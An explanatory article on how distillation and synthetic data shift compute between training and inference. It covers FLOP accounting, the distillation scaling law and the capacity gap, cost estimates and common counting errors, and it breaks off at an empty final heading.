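# How distillation and synthetic data shift compute between training and inference

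## Distillation, synthetic data and where compute is spent

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually the smaller of the two. It may learn from the teacher's probabilities or from text the teacher wrote. Text that a model has written or rewritten for training is called synthetic data. Developers distil because a small model takes little compute to run, and a good teacher can often make it better than ordinary training would. Producing the teacher's outputs requires inference, the same computation that answers a user's question, and totals of training compute commonly leave it out.

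### What a token costs

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often with more than 100,000 entries. From the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To generate text, the software uses those probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model's parameters are the numbers it uses to turn input into probabilities, and training adjusts them.

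A forward pass is one run of the model from input to probabilities. Almost all of its arithmetic is multiplying parameters by intermediate values and adding up the products, so each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token. Each of these is a floating-point operation, or FLOP (the plural is also FLOP). Running a model with N parameters therefore takes about 2N FLOP per token.

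Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how a small change in each parameter would change the model's error. It takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass, because each layer needs one round of multiplication to carry the error back to the layer before it and another to find the correction for its own parameters. This adds 4N FLOP per token to the forward pass's 2N, for a total of 6N, so training on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP.

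Running a single model takes a third as much compute per token as training it. With a teacher and a student, inference can easily take more compute than training. If the student has N parameters and the teacher has 10N, the teacher needs 20N FLOP for every token it writes or scores, while training the student on that token takes 6N.

In these rules, N is the number of active parameters, those the model uses for each token. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through a small part of the network. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI (2026) reports in *DeepSeek-V4* that its model DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and was pre-trained on 33 trillion tokens. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The 6ND rule gives about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for this stage. Using the total parameter count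 by mistake would overstate the compute by a factor of 33.

The 2N rule also ignores attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. Attention needs more compute per token as the text gets longer, so the omission hardly matters for short texts but matters a great deal at a million tokens. V4-Pro has about a third more active parameters than its predecessor, V3.2, but DeepSeek-AI estimates that it uses only 27% as many FLOP per token at that length, because its form of attention needs less compute.

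### Four ways of learning from another model

| Method | Who writes the text | What the student learns from | What it needs from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-label distillation | Anyone; often people, on the web | A probability for every possible next token | Probabilities |
| Teacher-written text | The teacher | The text alone | Text |
| Rewritten web text | A model, working from an existing page | The text alone | Text |
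| On-policy distillation | The student | The teacher's score for each token | Probabilities, at least for the tokens the student chose |

Suppose a training document contains the words "she poured the coffee into the mug". Ordinary training raises the student's probability for "mug" at that point and counts every other word as wrong. A teacher might put 0.5 on "cup", 0.3 on "mug" and 0.01 on "sink". In soft-label distillation the student tries to match all of these numbers, and so learns from one sentence that cups and mugs are near substitutes here and sinks are not. With q(a) for the teacher's probability of token a and p(a) for the student's, training minimises

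−Σ q(a) log p(a),

summed over the vocabulary. Ordinary training is the special case in which q is 1 for the token in the document and 0 for all others.

Here the teacher makes a forward pass over existing text instead of generating new text. Storing its output is difficult because a full set of probabilities contains many thousands of numbers per token. *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, Google, 2025) describes keeping a sparse approximation with k entries, which still multiplies storage and data traffic by k.

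Training on text written by the teacher requires much less than training on its probabilities. The student learns from the text as it would from any other document, so the method works through a commercial service that returns only words, and the two models can have different vocabularies. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) traces the method to work by Kim and Rush in 2016 and says that most recent distillation of language models uses it. Generating the text can take a lot of compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI compute, gives the example of phi-4, a Microsoft model for which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote training text. Generation came to about 25% of the pre-training compute budget, a share that Epoch AI calls relatively extreme. Epoch AI uses the word "distillation" only for training on probabilities, but a wider sense that includes training on text is more useful for counting compute,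 because the teacher has to run in both cases.

Rewriting starts from an existing page. A model might restate the page as a textbook passage or as questions and answers, or fill in the missing steps of a worked math problem. Because the facts come mostly from the page, the rewriting model may need less knowledge than one that writes from scratch, but it uses inference compute to read the source as well as to write the new version.

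All three of these methods train the student on text it did not write, which causes problems once the student is released and has to continue from its own text, mistakes included. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, give the example of a student that takes a wrong step in a mathematical solution, where the teacher's solution doesn't show how to continue from that step. They also cite an older result from imitation learning. If a learner errs at a small rate ε in situations its instructor would reach, its total error over T steps can grow as εT² in the worst case, because one mistake leads to unfamiliar situations where it makes more.

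On-policy distillation deals with this by letting the student write the response first. The teacher then processes the student's text and computes its own token probabilities at each position. The update makes the student more likely to choose tokens that the teacher rated as more probable than the student did, and less likely to choose those it rated as less probable. In the most common version, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the update uses only the teacher's probability for the token the student chose. DeepSeek-AI found this shortcut noisy and prone to unstable training, and compares probabilities across the whole vocabulary instead. To avoid storing all those probabilities, it saves the teacher's last internal state for each token and recomputes them during training.

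Even the version that uses the least compute requires the teacher's score for a token that the teacher did not pick, and plain text output does not include such scores. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a description of post-training software, notes that the teacher must also divide text into the same tokens as the student, because it scores the student's tokens directly. For developers who can obtain only text, Song and Zheng describe alternatives that use the teacher's answers to train a separate judge, or to draw up a marking scheme, for the student's responses. These methods assess each response as a whole, which gives the student less detailed feedback than a score on every token.

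On-policy training requires running both the student and the teacher throughout, which discourages some researchers. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) uses fixed text, partly because generating text with the student would have substantially increased the compute per training step.

### From ensembles to DeepSeek-V4

The name "distillation" comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They credit Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version of the strategy. Averaging the predictions of an ensemble of separately trained models reliably improves accuracy, but a company then has to run every model for each request. This is a problem because a product has to answer quickly and with little compute, while training can take much longer. Hinton and his colleagues therefore trained an ensemble, or one very large model,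 and then trained a small model to reproduce its probabilities.

Hinton and colleagues added a setting called temperature. A network produces a raw score for each possible answer and converts the scores to probabilities. Dividing the scores by a temperature above 1 before converting them makes the probabilities more even, which brings out the differences among unlikely answers. On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large "teacher" network made 67 errors and a smaller "student" network made 146. The student made 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 20. In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they corrected the student's general bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like only from the small probabilities that the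 teacher gave to "3" when it saw other digits. In speech recognition, a single distilled model kept more than 80% of the accuracy gained by using an ensemble of ten models.

Large laboratories still use distillation for its original purpose. *Gemma 2* (2024), on a family of small open models from Google, describes nearly the same soft-label method as Hinton and colleagues, applied to next-token prediction, and notes that Gemini 1.5 also used distillation. The Gemini Team distils the Gemini 2.5 models of "Flash" size and below, and justifies the extra storage by better quality at a reduced serving cost. According to Epoch AI, Meta distilled its small and medium Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

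DeepSeek-V4 uses distillation for another purpose, which is to merge the skills of several models. DeepSeek-AI first trains a separate specialist for each domain, such as mathematics, coding or following instructions. Each specialist is fine-tuned on selected examples and then trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training favours the attempts that score well. More than ten specialists then teach a single student, which writes its own responses and learns from the specialist that fits the task. This step replaced the mixed round of reinforcement learning used for the previous model. The teachers need not be larger than the student. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) describes training separate specialists and later merging them as increasingly common in frontier post-training, the stage that follows pre-training. The training compute for such a model includes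 the specialists' runs as well as the student's.

### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data or its compute. The basic form is

L(N,D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

L is the average error on unseen text, measured as the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited size and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. Researchers estimate E, A, B, a and b from many training runs of different sizes. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) raises the sum of the last two terms to a further power and reports a significantly better fit. Hoffmann and colleagues,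 whose 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla made the law well known, set that power to 1, which gives the formula above.

With a fixed budget of C = 6ND FLOP, a model with more parameters (N) must be trained on fewer tokens (D). The error is lowest where aA/N^a = bB/D^b. At that point, shifting a little compute between model size and data doesn't reduce the error. If a and b are about equal, the best N and the best D both grow as the square root of C, so their ratio stays constant. Busbridge and colleagues give the Chinchilla rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a budget of 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP trains a model of 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens.

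The same budget would also train a model of 5 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. Its error would be somewhat higher, but it would need half as much compute for every token it serves. This is called overtraining, and it is often the better choice for a popular model because, as Busbridge and colleagues note, inference typically uses significantly more compute than pre-training over a model's life. Distillation is an alternative to overtraining for getting a capable small model. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter does not carry over cleanly to mixtures of experts. V4-Pro, for example, was trained on about 21 tokens per total parameter and about 670 per active parameter.

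### Three uses of inference

Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, separates inference during training from inference at deployment. Inference during training needs to be divided further, into generation compute and rollouts. Generation compute is inference that produces or scores training data, whether a teacher model is writing text, assigning probabilities to existing text or grading a student model's response. Rollouts are a model's attempts at tasks during its own reinforcement learning. Serving compute is the inference used to answer users after release.

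The arithmetic is much the same in all three uses. DeepSeek-AI notes that rollouts involve no backward pass, and runs them with the same compressed parameters as the deployed model, so a chip producing rollouts does almost the same work as a chip serving customers. The uses differ in where the output goes, and sometimes it goes to more than one place, as when a company keeps a model's answers to customers and later trains on them.

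A model can also learn from its own inference. Ord recounts how AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, played 25,000 games against itself with a search procedure that called its network thousands of times to look ahead. Training then taught the network to predict, in a single pass, the moves the search had selected, so that using the skill gained through search took little compute. The improved network guided a better search, and the cycle repeated.

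Epoch AI lists three uses of compute in distillation, which are training the student, training the teacher and running the teacher to produce probabilities, and notes that current policies typically count only the first. Distilled models may therefore escape oversight under laws such as the EU's AI Act, which attach duties to an amount of training compute. Oversight may also be harder when compute is spread across separate sites. Ord argues that inference at deployment can be spread this way much more easily than training, and generating synthetic data may be just as easy to spread, because copies of a teacher can write different documents without exchanging information. Distillation also affects forecasts, because the basic scaling law has terms for model size (N) and data (D) but none for a teacher. A forecaster who enters only a distilled student's N and D will underestimate the model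 wherever the teacher has helped, and will miss the compute used to train and run the teacher.

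## How to count the compute behind a distilled model

A full count covers training the student, generating its data, scoring and filtering that data, and some share of the teacher's own training. Epoch AI's large database of training-compute totals includes pre-training and post-training but excludes synthetic data generation, so anyone using it for a distilled model has to work out the rest separately.

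### What each item costs

Training a student with N_S active parameters on D tokens takes 6N_S D FLOP. D includes repeats, so a token processed in two passes over the data counts twice. It also includes prompts, even if the developer trains the student only to predict the answers, because the student still processes them. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026), a study of small models that gives its full compute formula, follows both conventions. Freezing some of the student's parameters reduces the compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a report by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the compute for a frozen parameter at about 4 FLOP per token. Training still carries the error back through that parameter but doesn't compute an update for it.

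A teacher with N_T active parameters uses 2N_T FLOP for each token it writes, including tokens the student never sees, and the same amount for each token it reads. A teacher that rewrites web pages at about their original length therefore uses about twice as much compute as a count of its output tokens alone would give. Reasoning models can use far more because they write out their working before they answer. This working counts toward the total even if the developer discards it and keeps only the answers.

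The finished dataset doesn't show how much generated text its makers discarded. Erben and colleagues compare keeping the best of 10 responses to each prompt with keeping the best of 100. Both methods leave one response per prompt, but generating 100 takes ten times the compute.

In soft-label distillation, the teacher uses 2N_T FLOP per token of training text. The developer runs the teacher over the text once if they store its output probabilities, and on every training pass if they don't.

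Filtering data with simple rules or software tests takes almost no compute. A judge model with N_J parameters that processes all of the teacher's output adds 2N_J FLOP per generated token, so using the teacher as its own judge roughly doubles the compute used to produce the data.

### Generation compared with student training

Suppose the student trains once on D tokens and the keep rate is k. The teacher must then write D/k tokens, and

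generation / student training = (2N_T × D/k) / (6N_S D) = N_T / (3kN_S).

The number of training tokens, D, cancels out, so the ratio of generation compute to training compute is the same for a short fine-tuning run as for a long pre-training run. If the developer keeps all the generated text, generation takes more compute than training once the teacher is over three times the student's size. If the developer discards half the text, that threshold falls to one and a half times the student's size.

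In this invented example, a teacher with 400 billion active parameters was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The teacher then generates 2 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps half of them and trains a student with 8 billion parameters on that half once.

| Item | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Generation, including discarded text | 2 × 400 billion × 2 trillion | 1.6 × 10^24 |
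| Training the student | 6 × 8 billion × 1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^22 |

Generation takes 33 times as much compute as training the student. A total that includes only the student's training leaves out 97% of the compute, even excluding the teacher's own training. The example assumes a filter made of simple rules. A judge model with 8 billion parameters, reading all 2 trillion tokens, would add 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP, two-thirds of the compute used to train the student.

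These figures depend heavily on the keep rate. In the next table, the student always trains on 1 trillion tokens, but the number of tokens the teacher generates to produce them varies. The last column divides the generation compute equally among ten students of the same size that train on the same data.

| Keep rate | Tokens generated | Generation compute (FLOP) | Ratio to student training, one student | Ratio for each of ten students |
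|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 trillion | 8.0 × 10^23 | 17 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 2 trillion | 1.6 × 10^24 | 33 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 10 trillion | 8.0 × 10^24 | 167 | 17 |
| 1% | 100 trillion | 8.0 × 10^25 | 1,667 | 167 |

Generating the data takes more compute than training the teacher did if less than about 2% of the teacher's outputs are kept. Rates this low are plausible for hard problems, where a teacher may need many attempts to find a correct solution.

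Dividing generation compute equally among students is a convention. Once the data exist, an eleventh student adds only its own 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, and the developer may not know how many students will use the data. Repeated passes also spread the generation compute over more training, because the teacher generates the text only once. With m students that each make p passes over the data, the ratio becomes N_T / (3kpmN_S).

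### How much of the teacher's training to include

In the example, training the teacher took 750 times as much compute as training the student, so including it changes the total more than nearly any other choice. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for counting all the compute a developer uses upstream of the final system. They warn that developers could otherwise use a "distillation loophole", putting most of the compute into a teacher and reporting only the small amount used for the student. They exempt openly available models that a developer obtains for free. Under their approach, the total in the example is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP if the developer trained the teacher and 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP if the developer downloaded it.

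Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to train a teacher when the teacher's output is ordinary text that could serve any student, partly because nobody knows how to divide that compute up. Even if an experiment showed how much a teacher's text improved a student, the result would not convert into a share of the teacher's FLOP. They point to UltraFeedback, a dataset built with 17 models, many from companies that have not disclosed their compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* leaves open whether a small model's total should include the training of the larger model that wrote its data.

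The share of the teacher's training compute to count depends on the purpose of the count. For a developer deciding whether to distil from an existing teacher, the share is zero because that compute has already been used. If the developer builds the teacher only to produce one student, all of it counts. Busbridge and colleagues cover both cases by including or omitting the teacher-training term in their compute formula.

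When a teacher also serves customers, one option is to divide its training compute in proportion to use. If the example's teacher processes 200 trillion tokens over its lifetime, the 2 trillion it wrote for the student are 1% of that. The student's share is then 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, still 7.5 times the compute used to train the student itself. A weakness of this method is that it requires a forecast of how much people will use the teacher. It is therefore more careful to report the teacher's training compute on a separate line, so that readers can apply their own rule.

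### phi-4, AlphaGo Zero and reinforcement learning

The example's ratio of 33 between generation and training compute is far from Epoch AI's estimate for phi-4, in which generation took about 25% as much compute as pre-training. Most of the difference comes from how many times phi-4 trained on the same text. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja et al., 2024) describes a model with 14 billion parameters trained on about 10 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP for pre-training, so Epoch AI's estimate implies about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP for generation. In the report's data mixture, synthetic text made up 40% of the training tokens but contained only about 290 billion unique tokens, so phi-4 trained on each of them about 14 times. Training on the synthetic text took about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so generation took about 0.6 times as much. With a single pass over the same text, the ratio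 would have been close to 9.

The 25% figure is uncertain because OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o, the teacher. Abdin and colleagues report about 400 billion tokens of synthetic data. If GPT-4o had generated each token once and processed almost no input, using 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP would imply that it has about 260 billion active parameters. With half as many parameters, it would have had to process two tokens for every one in the dataset to use the same compute.

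The developers likely did extra processing that the 400 billion tokens don't include. They generated several answers to each question, then discarded the question if all the answers agreed, because it was too easy, or if none did, because it was too hard or ambiguous. They also had a model criticise and revise its own drafts, and they kept code examples only if they passed a check.

AlphaGo Zero is an extreme case in the other direction. Erben and colleagues estimate that searching for a single move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took 10^11, a ratio of search to training compute of 540. The same network was used for both, so one forward pass per move would have given a ratio of one third. A ratio of 540 therefore implies about 1,600 forward passes per move. The ratio rises in proportion to the number of times the generating model runs for each item it produces, even if the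 output is used only to train that same model.

Reinforcement learning for language models usually needs no such search. Without the search, the formula in *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* comes to 2N FLOP for each token in a rollout and 6N for each token used in training. If the model trains once on every rollout, rollouts use a quarter of the total compute. Many runs also compare the model with a frozen earlier copy to keep it from drifting too far, which adds 2N per token and lowers the rollouts' share to a fifth.

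Here too, discarding attempts raises the share of compute spent on generating them. In GRPO, the study's training method, the model makes several attempts at the same task and learns from how their scores compare. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the comparison teaches the model nothing, so some developers discard the group. In the simple case, the share rises from 25% to 40% if half the attempts are discarded, and to 77% if nine-tenths are.

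Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a 2025 reasoning model from DeepSeek, took one-fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model. If that fifth covers the whole process and a quarter of it was rollouts, the rollouts took about 5% as much compute as pre-training. The 5% is calculated from the formula, not measured from the run.

Inference that only tests a model does not produce its training data, so it belongs on a separate line from generation compute, though the two are easy to mix up. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a small study of models that learn from their own output, generated 5.3 billion tokens over 48 runs at a total cost of $3,171, and sampling cost more than training. But much of that sampling was evaluation. To test one version of the method, the researchers ran the model on 1,163 problems 128 times each at four points in training, which produced about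 600,000 responses, compared with roughly 270 training updates.

### Why FLOP, chip-hours and dollars disagree

Utilisation is the FLOP a chip performs on the model divided by its theoretical maximum over the same time. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind its database, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. Generation usually achieves less. In training, a chip works on many tokens at once because the whole text already exists. In generation, the model must finish one token before starting the next, and the chip has to load the parameters from memory again for each step. Processing many documents at once spreads that loading over more tokens, but the chip still often waits for data. A teacher that scores existing text avoids this problem because it can process all the tokens together. Soft-label distillation can therefore take fewer chip-hours than generating text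 with the same number of FLOP.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume a utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training. For reinforcement learning, which relies heavily on inference, they give a range of 5–20% in the main text but 1–10% in the appendix. Both passages describe the same simulation, and it is unclear which range the simulation used. The difference is substantial, since the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 10% for the first range and about 3% for the second.

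The next table converts the running example into chip-hours and dollars. The assumed chip has a maximum of 10^15 FLOP per second, about right for Nvidia's H100 at 16-bit precision, and rents for $2 an hour. The assumed utilisation is 30% for student training and 10% for generation.

| Item | FLOP | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 4.8 × 10^22 | 44,000 | $89,000 |
| Generation | 1.6 × 10^24 | 4.4 million | $8.9 million |

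Generation takes 33 times as many FLOP as student training but 100 times as many chip-hours. At 3% utilisation, it would take about 15 million chip-hours and cost $30 million. But 3% is probably too low an estimate for synthetic data. In reinforcement learning, chips often stand idle while the longest attempts finish, whereas a teacher that writes separate documents can move straight on to the next one.

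Estimating the FLOP used for generation from chip-hours alone can also go wrong. A utilisation of 40% is normal for training, but applying it to generation overstates the FLOP fourfold if the true figure is 10%. The number format also matters, because the same chip can perform about twice as many operations per second at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit. Erben and colleagues compared estimates from hardware with estimates from parameters and tokens for 23 models, and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Either method is therefore good enough for most purposes when estimating training compute. Estimates for generation have more room for error because its utilisation varies more.

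Measuring energy gives another result. In *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, Lambert and Luccioni (2026) measured the electricity used to fine-tune students of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on text from a 32-billion-parameter teacher, all on a single H100.

| Student | Energy for generation | Energy for student training | Measured ratio | Ratio from N_T / (3N_S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10.60 kWh | 5.35 kWh | 2.0 | 10.7 |
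| 7 billion | 10.60 kWh | 16.60 kWh | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 13 billion | 10.60 kWh | 28.65 kWh | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The formula in the last column assumes a single pass and no discards, so repeated passes over the text could account for part of the gap. Chip efficiency also contributes to the gap. The largest student needs 13 times as many FLOP per token as the smallest but used only 5.4 times as much energy, which suggests that training a very small model left much of the chip idle. These are small fine-tuning runs on one machine, and the ratios would not apply to a large data centre.

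Lambert and Luccioni also found that students needed slightly less training on the teacher's text than on the original data. This saving can offset the energy used to generate the text if enough students are trained on it. Based on their measurements, that takes about 11 training runs at 1 billion parameters, 6 at 7 billion and 2 or 3 at 13 billion. Their table gives 23 for the largest size, which looks like a misprint for "2–3". The teacher's text did not produce better students, and at the two larger sizes the original data produced clearly higher scores.

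Prices are often the only information available when the teacher belongs to another company. *SERA* (2026), a study of coding models, reports that one common method costs about $0.52 per worked example. In this method, software inserts a bug into a program, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 describes the problem and then fixes it. Anthropic has not published the model's size, so outsiders cannot apply the 2N rule. If the full $0.52 went to H100 time at $2 an hour, it would buy about 16 minutes. That corresponds to roughly 10^16 FLOP at 1% utilisation and 2 × 10^17 at 20%, and any profit margin would lower both figures. Casper and colleagues note that the buyer in such a case knows the cost exactly but can only estimate the compute.

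They also point out that a developer can trade money against compute. Replacing human writers with a teacher model can make a project cheaper but increase its compute, because human-written text is expensive but uses no FLOP, while the teacher generates text for little money using a lot of FLOP.

### What R&D budgets can and cannot reveal

Few developers report their generation compute, and total spending may not be a reliable way to infer it. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models.

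| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About $5 billion (2024) | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million (October 2024 to September 2025) | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million (July 2024 to June 2025) | 12.3% |

The spending figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from documents they published when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. OpenAI's figure is less certain because Epoch AI estimated it from press reports. Those reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing, a cost OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which doubles the research figure to $2 billion and brings the total to $5 billion. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, that share falls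 to about 12%.

The remaining 77–90% includes synthetic data generation, experiments at various scales, basic research and models that the companies never released. None of the three companies says how much went to each. Spending also doesn't translate directly into FLOP, because failed jobs, debugging and waiting between experiments lower utilisation. A company could spend 90% of its budget outside the final runs but perform less than 90% of its FLOP there.

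Some generation also falls outside the remainder. Denain and Wu include post-training in the final runs, so a released model's rollouts are counted there. Text generated by another company's model may not add to the developer's computing bill at all. Anthropic claims that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to distil it. Claude would have generated those answers on computers that Anthropic paid for, and MiniMax's computing bill would cover only the training on them. The remainder is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the generation compute behind a company's models.

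### Common errors

Double counting is the easiest mistake to make once the count includes more than the student. In the running example, ten students that share the data take 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP in total, including generation. Adding up ten separate totals, each with the full compute for generation, gives 1.6 × 10^25, about eight times the actual amount. Rollouts can also be counted twice if a developer's figure for reinforcement learning already includes them.

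Related models can also share a base. Casper and colleagues object that the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 leaves out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that helped to teach it. But R1 started from V3's pre-trained base. Adding all of R1's training compute to V3's would count that base twice, so the total should add only the compute DeepSeek used on R1 after the two models diverged. Erben and colleagues likewise recommend counting a shared base once when a developer trains models separately from it and then merges them.

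Omitting discarded text is harder to detect, because developers usually report the size of the dataset they trained on. Treating that size as the amount of text generated understates generation compute by a factor of 1/k, where k is the keep rate. That factor is 2 in the running example and 100 at a keep rate of 1%. If the keep rate is unknown, it's better to give results for several plausible rates than to assume that all the generated text was kept.

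Using the teacher's total parameters instead of its active ones has the opposite effect. If the example's teacher were a mixture of experts with 4 trillion total parameters, generation would appear to take 333 times as much compute as training the student. Making the same mistake with the student overstates the training compute, so generation looks less important than it is.

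## When to distil a small model instead of training it directly

Distilling a small model tends to work better than training it directly if a suitable teacher already exists and the student's training run is fairly short. If the developer has to train a teacher for just one student, direct training gives a lower error for the same compute. Both findings are about pre-training and come from Busbridge and colleagues, who describe their experiments as the largest controlled study of distillation they know of. The case for distillation is stronger for reasoning skills, where the alternative is reinforcement learning.

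### The distillation scaling law

Busbridge and colleagues trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens from the English part of C4, a large collection of web pages. Teachers and students trained on different parts of the collection. The students learned only from the teachers' soft labels, not from the actual next token. The researchers fitted their law to 697 distilled students and, for comparison, fitted an ordinary scaling law to 73 directly trained models.

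One set of experiments held the student fixed and varied the teacher's size and training tokens. When the researchers plotted the student's error against the teacher's error, the results fell on a single smooth curve for each student. A large teacher with little training and a small teacher with a lot of training produced equally good students if their own errors were equal. The law therefore contains the teacher's error, L_T, but not its size or its token count:

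L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × [A′/N_S^a′ + B′/D_S^b′]^g′

L_S is the error of a student with N_S parameters distilled on D_S tokens. The ordinary scaling law gives L₀, the error the same student would reach if trained directly on the same number of tokens. The remaining symbols are fitted constants.

The first term is the teacher's own error. The rest is the student's shortfall in copying the teacher, which is the product of three factors. The first factor, L_T^(−c₀), grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to copy. The second depends on how the teacher compares with the student. With the published constants, it is close to 1 for a teacher far better than the student and about 0.11 for a teacher whose error equals L₀, so a student closely copies a teacher of its own level. The third shrinks as the student gets larger or trains longer.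 Its data term is very small at the published values (about 0.2% of the size term for a 1-billion-parameter student trained on 20 billion tokens), so extra data helps almost entirely by lowering L₀.

The law fits the experiments to within about 1%, including some runs with stronger models than those used for the fit.

### Why a better teacher can make a worse student

A better teacher lowers the first term of the law but increases the shortfall. Past some point the shortfall grows faster than the first term falls, and the student gets worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The next table applies the law to a student with 198 million parameters and 128 billion training tokens, a combination that Busbridge and colleagues also trained. Each teacher was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Direct training on the same tokens would give the student a predicted error of 2.484.

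| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's error | Student's predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| 546 million | 2.515 | 2.542 |
| 975 million | 2.380 | 2.476 |
| 1.82 billion | 2.251 | 2.456 |
| 2.72 billion | 2.175 | 2.456 |
| 4.82 billion | 2.077 | 2.463 |
| 7.75 billion | 2.004 | 2.470 |

A student distilled from the smallest teacher is worse than one trained directly. The best teachers are about 10 to 14 times the student's size, and with larger teachers the student gradually gets worse. The differences in the last four rows are smaller than the law's typical error, but the trained models show the same U shape.

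A simplified mathematical case in the study shows how this can happen. The task is to reproduce a weighted sum of many simple functions. The teacher can use the first m of them and the student only the first n, and each model has a cap on the total size of its weights. Once m exceeds n, the teacher uses part of its cap on functions the student can't use, so it has to shrink its weights on the functions they share, and the student copies these smaller weights. The researchers found the same pattern in small networks trained on an artificial puzzle. Training a teacher of fixed size on more data also eventually hurt the student, so the gap doesn't depend only on size.

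### Who pays for the teacher

The compute for a distilled model is approximately

C = 6N_S D_S + x(2N_T D_S) + y(6N_T D_T),

where D_T is the number of tokens used to train the teacher. The first term is student training, the second is running the teacher over the student's text, and the third is training the teacher. Setting x and y to 0 or 1 gives four scenarios. (For their own calculations, Busbridge and colleagues replace 2N with a more exact count, since attention is a significant share of the compute in small models.)

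The last two columns of the table apply the formula to the running example, assuming the 400-billion-parameter teacher supplies probabilities for the student's 1 trillion tokens instead of generating the tokens.

| Scenario | When it applies | Compute counted (FLOP) | Tokens of direct training for the same compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher free (x = 0, y = 0) | The teacher exists and its probabilities are already stored | 4.8 × 10^22 | 1 trillion |
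| Inference paid (x = 1, y = 0) | The teacher exists, or will have other uses, but must still process the text | 8.5 × 10^23 | 18 trillion |
| Training paid (x = 0, y = 1) | The developer trains a teacher and reuses its stored probabilities for many students | 3.6 × 10^25 | 750 trillion |
| Both paid (x = 1, y = 1) | The developer trains a teacher for one student | 3.7 × 10^25 | 770 trillion |

If the teacher's compute isn't counted, distillation beats direct training up to a compute budget that grows with the student's size. Beyond that budget, direct training catches up. With unlimited data, both methods can reach the same lowest error, because models of the same size can represent the same functions however they are trained, but distillation reaches it only with exactly the right teacher.

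The pattern is the same when the budget counts the compute for running the teacher but not for training it. The teacher's size now matters, though, because every parameter adds to the compute needed per token. The best teacher is a small one trained for as long as possible. In a numerical search for the optimum, the teacher's training run grew to the largest value allowed, 10^17 tokens. As the budget grows, running the teacher takes a larger share of it.

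If the compute budget must also cover training the teacher, training a single student directly is better than distilling it, except at very large budgets, where the two methods come out about equal. The best teacher in this case is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the usual ratio, because that reaches a given teacher error with the least compute.

When the compute budget has to cover both training the teacher and running it, training the small model directly works better than distilling it. The best teacher for distillation depends on the size of the budget. With a small budget, it has the usual ratio of training tokens to parameters, and with a large budget, it is a small model trained on more tokens than that ratio suggests.

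One passage in the study's appendix conflicts with the last result. It reports that distillation saves about a quarter of the compute for a student of 500 million parameters, and about half for one of 10 billion, even when the teacher's training compute is counted. The same appendix states that direct training is always more efficient in that case. The scenario is probably mislabelled, as the savings would make sense for a teacher that already exists.

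### Where the advantage runs out

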